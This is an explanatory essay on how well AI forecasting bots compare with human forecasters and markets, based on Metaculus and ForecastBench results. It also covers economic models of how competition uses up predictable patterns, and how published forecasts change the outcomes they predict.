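In early 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. Many of the AI forecasters that took part were very simple programs. According to Metaculus, each one searched the news, passed the results to a language model with about 30 lines of instructions, asked for a probability five times and combined the answers. Before giving a probability, the model had to write down how much time was left, what would happen if nothing changed, and one way each outcome could come about. The model was also told that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

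### Search, averaging and recalibration

The best systems do more at each step. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one built by the start-up Cassi AI. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for articles on each, and filters the articles by relevance and date. Several language models then make forecasts, and another compares their reasoning and gives a final probability.

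In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) measured how much some of these steps contribute. In their system, built at the hedge fund Bridgewater, several copies of a model research the same question independently, each using what it finds to decide what to look up next. On questions from ForecastBench, the institute's test for AI forecasters, searching this way lowered the Brier score from 0.123 to 0.114. When the model had to write all its searches before seeing any results, the best score was 0.117.

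A single run of an AI forecaster is unreliable because it may miss a crucial article or start from the wrong historical frequency, and the same model can give different answers by chance. Averaging several runs removes much of this noise, just as averaging does for people's forecasts. When Alur and colleagues had another model read all the forecasts and choose a final number, the result was worse than a simple average because the model gave too much weight to unusual forecasts. It did better when they told it to look for disagreements between the runs and search further to resolve them.

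Language models also tend to hedge. According to Alur and colleagues, they may say 60% when the right answer is about 85%. The usual correction, called Platt scaling, works on the odds, which are p/(1 − p) for a probability p:

corrected odds = c × (stated odds)^a

The builder chooses a and c to fit past questions whose answers are known. If c is 1 and a is 2, a forecast of 60% becomes 69%, 90% becomes 99%, and 50% stays the same. Metaculus (2026) found that recalibration improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. But when a bot has misread a question, a more extreme forecast worsens its score. In autumn 2025, 38% of the prize-winning builders set a maximum and minimum probability for their bots' forecasts.

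### How much comes from the language model

In the first year of Metaculus's bot tournaments, the choice of language model mattered most. A bot running OpenAI's o3 model with the standard instructions finished second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025. By early 2026, the best of these simple bots finished only 18th out of 173, because other builders had learned to get better forecasts from the same kind of model.

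Metaculus estimates that building a good program around a language model improves its forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models themselves. In autumn 2025 the five best bots with such programs scored 5 to 11 points more per question than a simple bot, while new models were gaining about 0.9 points a month. Dividing that lead by the monthly gain gives 6 to 12 months. The estimate is probably somewhat high, because the five best of 134 bots are likely to have had some luck. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* put general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised forecasters.

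More reasoning also helps. Metaculus ran eight models at two settings, and all eight scored higher at the setting that let them reason for longer. GPT-5.1, for example, averaged 11.3 points with more reasoning and 4.6 without it. The models all answered the same questions, so these are not eight independent tests, but the result is fairly direct evidence that extra computation improves forecasts of politics and economics. With more reasoning, the newer GPT-5.2 scored 8.6, lower than GPT-5.1, though luck could explain that difference.

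### Bots against professionals

Metaculus has also compared bots with ten professional forecasters ("Pros"), whom it selects for their record on the site. The Pros have three days for each question and can see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts, but they make their own in the last 90 minutes before the question closes, so they have slightly more recent news. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on other questions and uses the median of their forecasts, or an average when the answer is a number.

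For each question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. Zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros did better. Suppose the Pros state the best possible probability for an event, 70%. If the bots say 60%, they will lose an average of 2.2 points on questions like this. To lose 20 points, they would have to say about 39%.

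| Tournament | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935, from which the last interval is calculated. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance 93.5% of the time. The teams could still differ in skill, because the interval includes a true lead of six points for either one. That lead would be larger than the advantage from forecasting 70% instead of 60% in the example.

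The best individual people still forecast better than the best bots. In summer 2026, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, although bots took four of the top ten places, up from one in spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the team of ten. Adding hundreds of weaker bots pulls the average away from the best forecasts.

The spring result also depended on a few large wins. Metaculus reports that the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by wider margins. The bots were ahead on questions that asked for a number, such as the price of petrol, and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Only 27 questions asked for a number and only nine were multiple-choice, so this pattern may not last.

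### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal contest in which people and bots answer the same questions, such as what the price of Brent crude oil will be. AIs also came second and fifth. In the previous Cup, people came first and second, and a bot came third. According to Hindustan Times, the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent under 150 hours and about $2,000 on his bot, which beat bots from four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million.

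The win is weaker evidence than the comparison with the Pros. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says a Cup has about fifty questions and warns that luck plays a large part. By the earlier calculation, it takes about 340 questions to distinguish a perfect forecaster from one who is off by ten percentage points. The Cup also rewards forecasters for staying close to the right answer longer, and a bot can easily revise its forecasts day and night.

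How well a bot ranks also depends on which people it is compared with. In the spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus's own simple bots placed 33rd among 1,130 people, in the top 3%. But it also placed 33rd among the 54 people who had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, in the lower half of that group.

Some experienced forecasters have changed their minds about AI. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In August 2026 he wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026) that AI forecasters were now close. He works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts, so he has an interest in the answer, though he was in the same profession when he doubted them.

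### The claim of parity with superforecasters

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. Each round of this test has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as stock prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

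Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. Across both kinds of question, the Forecasting Research Institute could not distinguish the system's accuracy from theirs (p = 0.41). The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, which means only that the data did not rule out equal accuracy. The institute wrote that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

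The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024 and answered different questions from the new AI systems. To compare them on market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market price's Brier score from each forecaster's. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that the superforecasters scored 0.083 on the 57 market questions with known answers, while the market price scored 0.100. Their adjusted score was therefore −0.017, which is worse than Cassi's −0.022 because lower scores are better.

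Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasters stopped competing two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so the claim it disputes threatens its business. Using the 2024 scores can still be fair, because each side is measured against the market of its own time. If market prices have become more accurate since then, today's AI systems have a harder benchmark to beat. But superforecasters might also score better today, because people now use AI too. Metaculus cites a study of 991 people in which help from a GPT-4 model improved forecasting accuracy by 24% to 28%.

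Good Judgment also points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams. ForecastBench uses the median of their answers, which keeps the benefit of averaging but loses most of what they would learn from discussion. Metaculus's Pros make new forecasts each season and can talk to one another, so its comparison has neither an outdated baseline nor isolated forecasters. The Pros are not the same people as the superforecasters, but the bots' near-draws with them make it less likely that those two problems alone explain the parity result.

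A more serious objection is that dataset questions favour machines, which can quickly look up past values and work out how often a series has risen or fallen. Good Judgment argues that many market questions are also of this type, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A system that answers such questions well has not shown that it can judge a new diplomatic crisis, but it would still be useful to a business that needs forecasts of prices or sales.

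The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Until that round produces enough answers, the institute's claim depends on the forecasts from 2024.

### Beating the price or copying it

ForecastBench supplies a recent market price with each market question, so a system could score well by repeating that price. According to Good Judgment, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Independent forecasters who read the same news would also often agree, but probably not that closely.

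Dominus recounted the market scores of 527 entrants as of 11 August 2026. The market price was significantly more accurate than 442 of them. No entrant was significantly more accurate than the price after the analysis corrected for the number of tests. This correction is needed because, among several hundred forecasters with no real advantage, a few will seem to have one by luck. Without it, only Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the price.

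Dominus considers the uncorrected results fair for the superforecasters and Cassi's system, because other people had singled them out before the recount. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which had drawn attention because it already led on much of the same data.

The recount is also a harder test than Dominus's summary suggests. The summary refers to the price entrants were shown, but the test uses the price ten days later, when the forecasts were due. Where both prices are known, the later one scored 0.077 and the earlier one 0.084. A system that repeated the price it was shown would therefore fail the test by about 0.008, and Cassi's margin over that earlier price was probably nearer 0.030 than 0.022. However, entrants with search tools may have looked up the newer price.

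A model that cannot search forecasts much better when it is given the market price. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, ForecastBench's own simple models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by repeating the price unchanged, so their own reasoning made the forecasts worse than the price alone.

AIA Forecaster did much better without the price. Alur and colleagues gave it 76 market questions and blocked its access to the main prediction markets. The table shows its Brier scores. The market price alone scored 0.096.

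| | Price withheld | Price supplied |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Searches it chose itself | 0.085 | 0.075 |

With search, the system forecast more accurately than the market price, even without seeing that price. But Alur and colleagues ran this test on past events, and a search engine can reveal what happened later even when it is set to return only older articles. They estimated that 1.65% of search results contained such a leak. Each forecast draws on several results, so leaks could affect a larger share of forecasts, though the researchers concluded that their findings held. Metaculus says it doesn't trust tests on past events to prove that a bot is as good as a superforecaster, but it considers this one the most careful.

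In a larger test, market prices were more accurate than two AI forecasters. Alur and colleagues chose 322 heavily traded questions about politics, economics and technology, and made forecasts at five dates for each. The market price scored 0.111, AIA Forecaster 0.126 and OpenAI's o3 model 0.132, where lower is better. But combining the price with AIA Forecaster's forecasts gave a better score than the price alone.

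A less accurate forecast can improve a better one if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the market is typically off by 10 percentage points and the AI by 15, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. An average that gives the AI one seventh of the weight is then typically off by 9.8 points. Giving the AI some weight improves on the market alone as long as the correlation is below 10/15, the ratio of their typical errors. An AI that only copied the market and added random errors would not improve the forecast.

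In July 2026 the Financial Times tested an AI system on Federal Reserve rate decisions since November 2024, alongside market prices and superforecasters. Good Judgment reports that the AI matched the market and that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions. In its reasoning for the April 2026 meeting, the AI wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". The newspaper concluded that the AI could not yet judge where the market was wrong.

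This test covered only about 14 decisions. One success Good Judgment describes came in September 2025, when superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100% and the market put it in the low 90s. The Fed did cut, so the superforecasters' Brier score on that question was better than the market's, but by less than 0.01. If the Fed had not cut, they would have scored 1, the worst possible score.

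### What the trend shows

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute estimated that the best language models were improving by 0.016 Brier points a year on ForecastBench. GPT-4.5 then scored 0.101, and superforecasters scored better, at 0.081. According to Metaculus, if the trend continued in a straight line, models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

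In February, Metaculus (2026) projected from its own data that simple bots with a single set of instructions would overtake the Pros by mid-2027. If better surrounding programs put bots about nine months ahead, the best bots would catch up around autumn 2026. The close results in 2026 therefore fit the earlier trend.

AI has improved much faster in mathematics and programming than in forecasting. About a year after AI achieved a gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad, de Neufville wrote that language models could solve important open problems. But the rates of progress are hard to compare. A perfect solver scores 100% on a mathematics test with correct answers, whereas irreducible uncertainty sets a floor below which no forecaster's expected Brier score can fall, and nobody knows where that floor is for ForecastBench.

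The table shows how much the share of avoidable error that a gain of 0.016 would remove from GPT-4.5's score of 0.101 depends on the unknown floor.

| Assumed floor | Avoidable error | Share removed in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.071 | 23% |
| 0.06 | 0.041 | 39% |
| 0.08 | 0.021 | 76% |

The yearly improvement in AI forecasts is consistent with an error floor of either 0.08 or 0.03. If the floor is 0.08, superforecasters are already almost as accurate as anyone could be, and AI progress will soon have to slow down. If it is 0.03, AI could keep improving at the same rate for years.

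Apparent plateaus have misled people before. After the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus saw "no clear trend emerging" in the bots' scores against the Pros, and their score that quarter was the worst so far. In the next comparison, the gap almost disappeared. The small change between spring and summer 2026 is well within what luck could produce (p = 0.784). Bots may be approaching a limit or about to pull ahead of the Pros.

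If most AI systems copy market prices, their scores will plateau near the market's accuracy, even if a system that did more of its own research could do better. The Pros may also improve with the help of AI, in which case the gap between them and the AI systems would stay the same even as both got better.

Published scores can also change for reasons unrelated to forecasting. On ForecastBench's index, the superforecasters' result on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 in four months of 2026, although they had made no new predictions. Dominus traced the fall to the pool of questions, which had become harder. The index depends on how difficult the whole pool is for the market.

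### Forecasts further ahead

Most of these results concern events no more than a few months ahead. The Metaculus Cup, for example, covers events up to four months ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thought people still had an advantage when forecasting years ahead. AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test this claim.

Testing a model on questions from years ago would avoid the wait, but models are bad at ignoring outcomes they already know, even when told to. Metaculus cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier score between models told to pretend they didn't know the outcome and models that didn't know it. An older model trained only on data from before the outcome would avoid this problem but lack the abilities of the newest models.

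Even over short periods, AI systems that do well on ordinary questions may not do as well on other kinds. A conditional forecast estimates how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute's staff still thought AI systems were less accurate than top superforecasters.

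Policymakers usually want to know about causes, which are even harder to predict. A bad economy might help the Democrats win and also lead to a crash, so even a correct forecast that a crash is more likely if they win would not show that their victory would cause it. The institute is studying causes with Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and play on. As in the Music Lab experiment, they can then observe a range of outcomes from the same starting point. But the rules of a game are fixed, and the best forecaster of a game may not be the best at forecasting an economy.

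Forecasters have also continued to underestimate AI progress. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Astral Codex Ten lists this among several such failures. Starting from the historical frequency of similar events usually works well, but it can fail when the rate of change is increasing. The failures may be closer to one mistake than to many, because a forecaster who expects slow progress will be wrong about all the related questions at once.

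In early 2027, Metaculus will host a contest that tests forecasts over a slightly longer range, with questions about events up to the end of that year. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* invites AI forecasters to compete with people for the prizes. The contest will have only about 35 questions, enough to reveal a large weakness at that range but too few to separate forecasters of similar skill.

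## How competition uses up predictable patterns

A trader who correctly forecasts the oil price will usually buy or sell, which moves the price, whereas someone who makes the same forecast on Metaculus has no effect on it. When enough traders act on a pattern, it disappears.

Suppose when a small company publishes good news on a Monday, its shares typically rise from $100 to $105 by Friday because many investors are slow to read the news. A trader who has noticed this buys on Monday. Her order pushes the price to $102, leaving a rise of only $3 for the rest of the week. Other traders see the remaining $3 and buy too, until Monday's price reaches $105. The shares then no longer rise during the week, so someone who finds the pattern in old data and bets on it earns nothing.

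The traders were right that the shares were worth $105, and anyone can now read that forecast in the price. The same thing happens on a prediction market. A contract that pays $1 if the Fed cuts rates might cost 60 cents when the best available forecast puts the chance of a cut at 70%. Informed traders then buy it until it costs about 70 cents. The price becomes a better forecast, but the traders lose their advantage over people who just read it.

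### Why some predictability remains

The efficient-market hypothesis describes the extreme case of this process. As Knowledge at Wharton summarises it, stock prices immediately reflect all available information. If that were strictly true, no forecaster, however intelligent, could use that information to beat the market.

Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), pointed out a contradiction in the strict version of the efficient-market hypothesis. Gathering information costs money, so nobody would pay to gather any if prices already contained all of it. But if nobody gathered information, prices would contain none, and someone could profit by gathering it.

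In their model, a share will pay its owner

u = θ + ε

where a trader can learn θ by paying a cost, c, and nobody can learn ε in advance. Traders who have paid buy more when θ is high, which raises the price, so everyone else can learn something about θ for free. They can't learn it exactly, because the number of shares on offer also varies at random, and a high price may only mean that few people are selling. This noise in the price has a variance proportional to 1/λ², where λ is the fraction of traders who have paid.

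To see how this affects the informed traders' advantage, suppose θ and ε each have a variance of 1, as does the noise in the price when 10% of traders are informed. An informed trader's average squared error is then always 1, because ε is the only part they can't predict.

| Traders who are informed | Squared error of someone who reads only the price | Excess over an informed trader |
|---|---|---|
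| None | 2.00 | 100% |
| 10% | 1.50 | 50% |
| 20% | 1.20 | 20% |
| 40% | 1.06 | 6% |

Each new informed trader makes the price a better forecast and so reduces what the others gain from being informed. Traders stop paying when the advantage only just covers the cost, which happens when

price reader's squared error / informed trader's squared error = exp(2ac)

where a measures how strongly traders dislike risk. If the right-hand side is 1.2, 20% of traders become informed. Halving the cost raises that to about 31% and cuts the excess error from 20% to about 10%. If the supply of shares becomes more erratic, more traders pay for information, until the price is exactly as informative as before.

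Forecasters therefore profit from being more skilled than their rivals. This advantage shrinks as rivals catch up, but it does not disappear as long as skill costs money to acquire. In the model, anyone can buy the same information at the same price. A forecaster with an ability that nobody else could buy might keep a larger advantage, although her trades would reveal part of what she knew.

### A bar that defeats its forecasters

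The argument doesn't depend on prices. *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) uses the example of El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe with Irish music on Thursdays. Each week, a hundred people decide whether to go. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up, so each person goes only if they expect fewer than 60. They can't consult one another, and they know only how many people came in past weeks.

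Any forecast that all 100 people share turns out wrong because they all act on it. If they all expect 40 people, all 100 go, and if they all expect 80, nobody goes. People can be right only if their forecasts differ, so a cleverer forecasting method doesn't help once everyone uses it.

Arthur simulated this by giving each person several simple rules for predicting attendance, such as "the same as last week" or "the same as five weeks ago". Each person acted on whichever of her rules had been most accurate so far. If 35 people came last week and 76 came five weeks ago, someone using the first rule would go and someone using the second would stay at home.

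Average attendance always settled at 60. The rules in use settled into a stable mix, with about 60% forecasting attendance below 60 and 40% above, although individual people kept changing their rules. If 70% had forecast a crowded bar for a while, only about 30 people would have come, and the rules that predicted low numbers would have gained followers. Cycles did not last, because people who expected a crowd after seeing one three weeks earlier stayed at home and so prevented it.

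An outsider could predict the long-run average attendance very well, but attendance on a particular Thursday much less well. If each person went independently with a probability of 60%, attendance would typically differ from 60 by about five. But Arthur's simulation involved no randomness once it had started, so someone who knew every person's rules and the past attendance could have calculated each week's number exactly, as long as she didn't reveal her prediction.

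Arthur wrote that he would be surprised if more intelligent rules changed these results in any important way. He did not test this, and the bar problem is poorly suited to testing it because the people in it can be better than their rivals only by having different rules.

### The minority game

In *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (1997), the physicists Challet and Zhang turned the bar into a simpler game that makes such comparisons possible. An odd number of players, N, each choose side A or side B, and those on the less popular side win a point. The game resembles a market, where sellers do well when most people want to buy.

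Players know only which side won each of the last m rounds, where m is their memory. With a memory of three rounds, there are 2³ = 8 possible histories, such as A, A, B. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for each history, so there are 2⁸ = 256 strategies. Each player draws a few strategies at random, tracks how well each would have done, and plays the one with the best record.

Researchers soon found that the behaviour of the game depends mainly on one ratio:

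α = 2^m / N

This ratio is the number of histories that players can tell apart, divided by the number of players. Researchers measure predictability by how often A wins after each history. If A wins 50% of the time after every history, the past m results don't help predict the next one.

Challet and Marsili, in *Phase Transition and Symmetry Breaking in the Minority Game* (1999), explained where the patterns come from and how they disappear. Each player has two strategies, which agree for about half of the histories, so she always makes the same choice after those histories. These fixed choices make one side win more often after a given history. The other players adapt to exploit this pattern, which weakens it. The pattern weakens further as more players join, and it disappears once α falls below about 0.34. The table applies that threshold to four games.

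| Memory (m) | Players (N) | α | Do the last m results help to predict the next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 101 | 0.32 | No |
| 6 | 101 | 0.63 | Yes |
| 6 | 201 | 0.32 | No |
| 7 | 201 | 0.64 | Yes |

*Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, by Savit, Manuca and Riolo, reports simulations with 101 players that fit the first two rows. When players remembered fewer than six past rounds, none of them won more than half of the rounds in the long run, but some did when players remembered six or more.

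Even in the unpredictable phase, the results are not random. Suppose A wins after a particular history. Every table that recommended A gains a point, so the next time that history occurs, players choose A if either of their tables recommends it. Only about a quarter of players have two tables that both recommend B, so about three quarters choose A, and A loses. Over many rounds, A and B win equally often after this history, so players with the same memory see no pattern, but someone with a longer record could see one. In a game where everyone had a memory of four, Savit and colleagues found that the last four results contained no information about the next one, but the last five did.

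So "unpredictable" here means unpredictable for players with a given memory. As a group, these players did worse than if they had all chosen sides by tossing coins, because too many of them kept choosing the same side. A market can therefore be very wasteful even when it is efficient in the sense that its traders can't find any more patterns.

### What a longer memory is worth

A longer memory helps a player whose rivals have shorter ones. Challet and Zhang mixed players with memories from one to ten in a population of 1,001. Those with longer memories won more often, but the advantage stopped growing at a memory of about six.

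In *Enhanced winnings in a mixed-ability population playing a minority game* (1999), Johnson, Hui and colleagues tested how many players can share the advantage. Their game had 101 players, some who remembered the last three rounds and others who remembered the last six. The long-memory group won more than half of its rounds on average as long as it made up no more than about 55% of the players. Above that share, too many of its members were competing with one another. If everyone has the same memory, the average player cannot win more than 49.5% of the time, since at most 50 of the 101 can be in the winning minority.

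Johnson and colleagues tested whether the long-memory players were using the past by replacing the true record of results with a random one. The long-memory players then always did worse than a coin toss. Their profits had come from patterns that the short-memory players left in the record.

The true record matters when some players have longer memories than others. This seems to conflict with *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game* (1999), in which Andrea Cavagna claimed that the game's main features do not depend on memory. He also replaced the record with random histories, and the overall results stayed the same. In *The Minority Game*, a review of this research, Moro concluded that the model leaves no room for forecasting from an understanding of the past. But Cavagna's players all had the same memory. When such players have already used up the patterns they can see, a false record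 works as well as a true one.

When everyone's memory grows by the same amount, no player gains an advantage over the others, but the group may still benefit. With 101 players and two strategies each, lengthening everyone's memory from three rounds to six reduces crowding, so more players win each round. It also raises α, which makes the results more predictable, whereas adding players makes them less predictable. Predictability rises because a longer memory multiplies the possible histories, while each player still has only two strategies for responding to them. A machine that could remember more and also work out better responses would probably leave fewer patterns behind.

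Challet and Marsili note that a single player would gain from having more strategies, but that in the predictable phase everyone would win less if all players had more.

It isn't certain that competition favours longer memories over time. Challet and Zhang regularly replaced the worst player with a copy of the best, occasionally changing the copy's memory slightly. Average memory rose from two in what they called an arms race, then levelled off. Li, Riolo and Savit, in *Evolution in Minority Games II. Games with Variable Strategy Spaces*, got a very different result. After every 20,000 rounds, they gave some of the poorest players new random strategies, often with a different memory. In games with 401 players, those with a memory of about six did best at first. After hundreds of these replacements, players with memories of up to about six were all similarly rich, and those with longer memories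 were poor.

The value of a longer memory therefore depends on who else is playing and on how losing players change. The game is a very simplified market. Moro points out that it has no price and that real traders do not all want the same thing from a trade. It also has no outside news, so its players can only learn about one another.

### How fast published patterns fade

Stock markets offer a direct test, because academics publish the patterns they find. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016) followed 97 characteristics that studies had found to predict US stock returns. For each characteristic, they measured the profit from buying shares with high predicted returns and betting against those with low predicted returns.

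Profits were 26% lower than in the original data in the years after each study's data ended but before publication, and 58% lower after publication. A pattern that earned 10% a year in the original data would have earned 7.4% and then 4.2%. The 26% drop is mostly because researchers had searched through many patterns and some looked stronger than they were, although some traders may have heard of the results before publication. McLean and Pontiff attribute the additional drop of 32 percentage points to traders who learned from the publications.

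More of the profit remained in shares that were risky or hard to trade. This follows from Grossman and Stiglitz's argument, because traders leave a pattern alone when exploiting it costs more than it earns. Publishing a pattern is therefore not always enough to remove it. Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller (2020), in *Anomalies across the Globe*, examined 241 such patterns in 39 countries and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Professional traders may find it too expensive to exploit the patterns elsewhere.

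The same process has begun with language models. Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, asked ChatGPT whether each of thousands of news headlines was good or bad for the company's share price. They used headlines from after its training data ended, so it could not have memorised the outcomes. Its answers predicted the next day's returns, especially for small companies and after bad news. In later versions of the paper, they report that the profits from trading on its answers shrank as more people used language models.

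Traders adopting the method would explain the decline, but this is weaker evidence than McLean and Pontiff had, because they could compare 97 patterns that became public at different times. ChatGPT became available to everyone at once, so other changes in the market over the same few years could also explain the decline. The profits were also largest in small companies' shares, where trading costs reduce profits the most.

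### The profits claimed for AI forecasters

In 2026 developers of AI forecasters began to report large profits on prediction markets. According to Hindustan Times, a developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, the sixth-best return in the site's history. The start-up FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on a portfolio of $100,000. At a conference on prediction markets, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also heard from a founder who said his company was beating the stock market by 25%, with bets arranged so that a general rise or fall in prices would not affect the result. Alexander believed these people but noted that the stock market result could be luck.

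Luck could easily explain FutureSearch's 6%. If the company had placed 100 even bets of $1,000 each with no skill, it would typically have won or lost about $10,000.

The Kalshi fortune is harder to explain that way. The developer multiplied his money by about 55,000. Someone without skill who bets at fair prices has at most one chance in 55,000 of ever doing that, however they arrange their bets. If 100,000 people had each gambled $35 as boldly as possible, one or two might have succeeded, and journalists would have heard only about them. But few people gamble like that for months, and fees lower the odds further. He probably had a real advantage, though whether he made $200,000 or $2 million from it may have depended on luck.

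The advantage need not have been large. A trader who wins 60% of her bets at even odds, and stakes a fifth of her money on each, would typically multiply her money by 55,000 after about 540 bets. At one bet a week, this would take more than ten years. Alexander points out that a person may take hours to find and analyse a mispriced market, while an AI can bet on hundreds of markets every week. So the profit may have come more from betting quickly on many markets than from unusually accurate forecasts.

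Preseen's record in contests fits this explanation. Its bot came third in the spring Metaculus Cup, but had dropped to 40th partway through the summer one and finished outside the top five. It did win a Metaculus tournament on finance. Contest entrants all forecast the same questions, whereas a trader can pick those where the price looks wrong, so a system that is less accurate than the market overall can still make money from it.

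These reports also come from people who sell AI forecasts or build the systems that make them. Founders whose bots lost money have little reason to talk about it at conferences.

### When everyone has a similar forecaster

Alexander asked the Preseen developer whether he could multiply his money by the same factor again, which would have made him worth more than $100 billion. The developer said no, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and other people with similar AIs were starting to compete with him for the rest. A trader with $35 can also buy almost any contract without moving its price, which is not true of a trader with $2 million.

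Some readers of Astral Codex Ten objected that if AI forecasters become much better than people, everyone will use them and nobody will be able to profit. Others answered that new information arrives every second, so mispriced contracts will keep appearing, though faster traders will correct them sooner. Both can be right. Some profit may remain, but a trader whose system is no better than her rivals' will earn little more than the system costs to run.

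That cost is falling fast. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, cheaper information makes prices more accurate and reduces informed traders' advantage. Some start-ups are therefore looking for information their rivals lack. The British company Mantic gives its AI specialised, paywalled data, and Preseen is trying to score news pundits on their past accuracy to decide which ones its AI should use.

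Other costs will not fall just because forecasters improve. A reader who works as a high-speed trader wrote that fees and the gap between buying and selling prices can make greater speed worthless. If the best offer to buy a contract is 20 cents and the best offer to sell is 80, the prices provide hardly any forecast. Better forecasters could narrow that gap, but only until it no longer covers their fees and risks.

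Market prices can also be wrong for distant events, because traders have to lock up their money until the question is settled. Suppose an event three years away has a 70% chance, the prediction market pays no interest and a bank pays 5% a year. Even a trader who knows the true chance should pay no more than about 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens. The price could stay about ten points too low for years, and superhuman forecasters would have no reason to correct it.

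Grossman and Stiglitz also expected trading to nearly stop when information becomes so cheap that almost everyone has it, because traders who agree have little reason to trade. In their model, informed traders all learn the true value of θ. If most traders instead relied on similar AIs with the same mistaken belief, their trades would push the price towards a mistaken value, and a forecaster who didn't share that belief could again make a profit.

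## How people and machines react to forecasts and to each other

A trader's forecast affects a market only through the orders she places, but a published forecast can change the outcome even if the forecaster never acts on it, because other people do. When a traffic service predicts that a route will be quiet, drivers switch to it and it fills up, so the forecast tends to be self-defeating. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it displays the clip prominently and she becomes more likely to watch it, so the forecast tends to be self-fulfilling. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes both as performative predictions, which change the outcome they predict because people act on them.

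### An announcement that allows for its own effect

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, argued that people's reactions to forecasts made it impossible to forecast the economy with theory and statistics alone. A forecast with enough authority would change what firms and buyers did, which would make it wrong. If the forecaster corrected it, people would react to the correction too.

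In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, showed that the corrections need not go on forever. Suppose that 60% of voters would turn out if pollsters announced a turnout of 50%. Each extra point in the announcement then keeps half a point of voters at home, because they think their votes matter less. If the pollsters announce f per cent,

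turnout = 60 − 0.5(f − 50)

If the pollsters announce that turnout will be 60%, actual turnout is 55%. If they announce 55%, it is 57.5%. But if they announce 56.7%, actual turnout is also 56.7%.

There is a turnout forecast that will come true when announced, provided that turnout responds continuously to the announcement, meaning without sudden jumps. Turnout cannot be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%. As the announced forecast rises from 0% to 100%, turnout minus the forecast therefore starts at or above zero and ends at or below it, so it must equal zero for at least one forecast.

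To find that value, the pollsters need to know what turnout would follow one announcement and how strongly voters respond to a change in it. Even a rough estimate of the response helps. If the pollsters put it at 0.3 instead of 0.5, they would announce 57.7% and turnout would be 56.2%, an error of 1.5 points. If they ignored the response and announced 60%, the error would be 5 points. But they can't estimate the response from a history of similar announcements, because it doesn't show how turnout changes when the announcement does. They have to vary what they announce, or find elections in which someone else varied the announcement.

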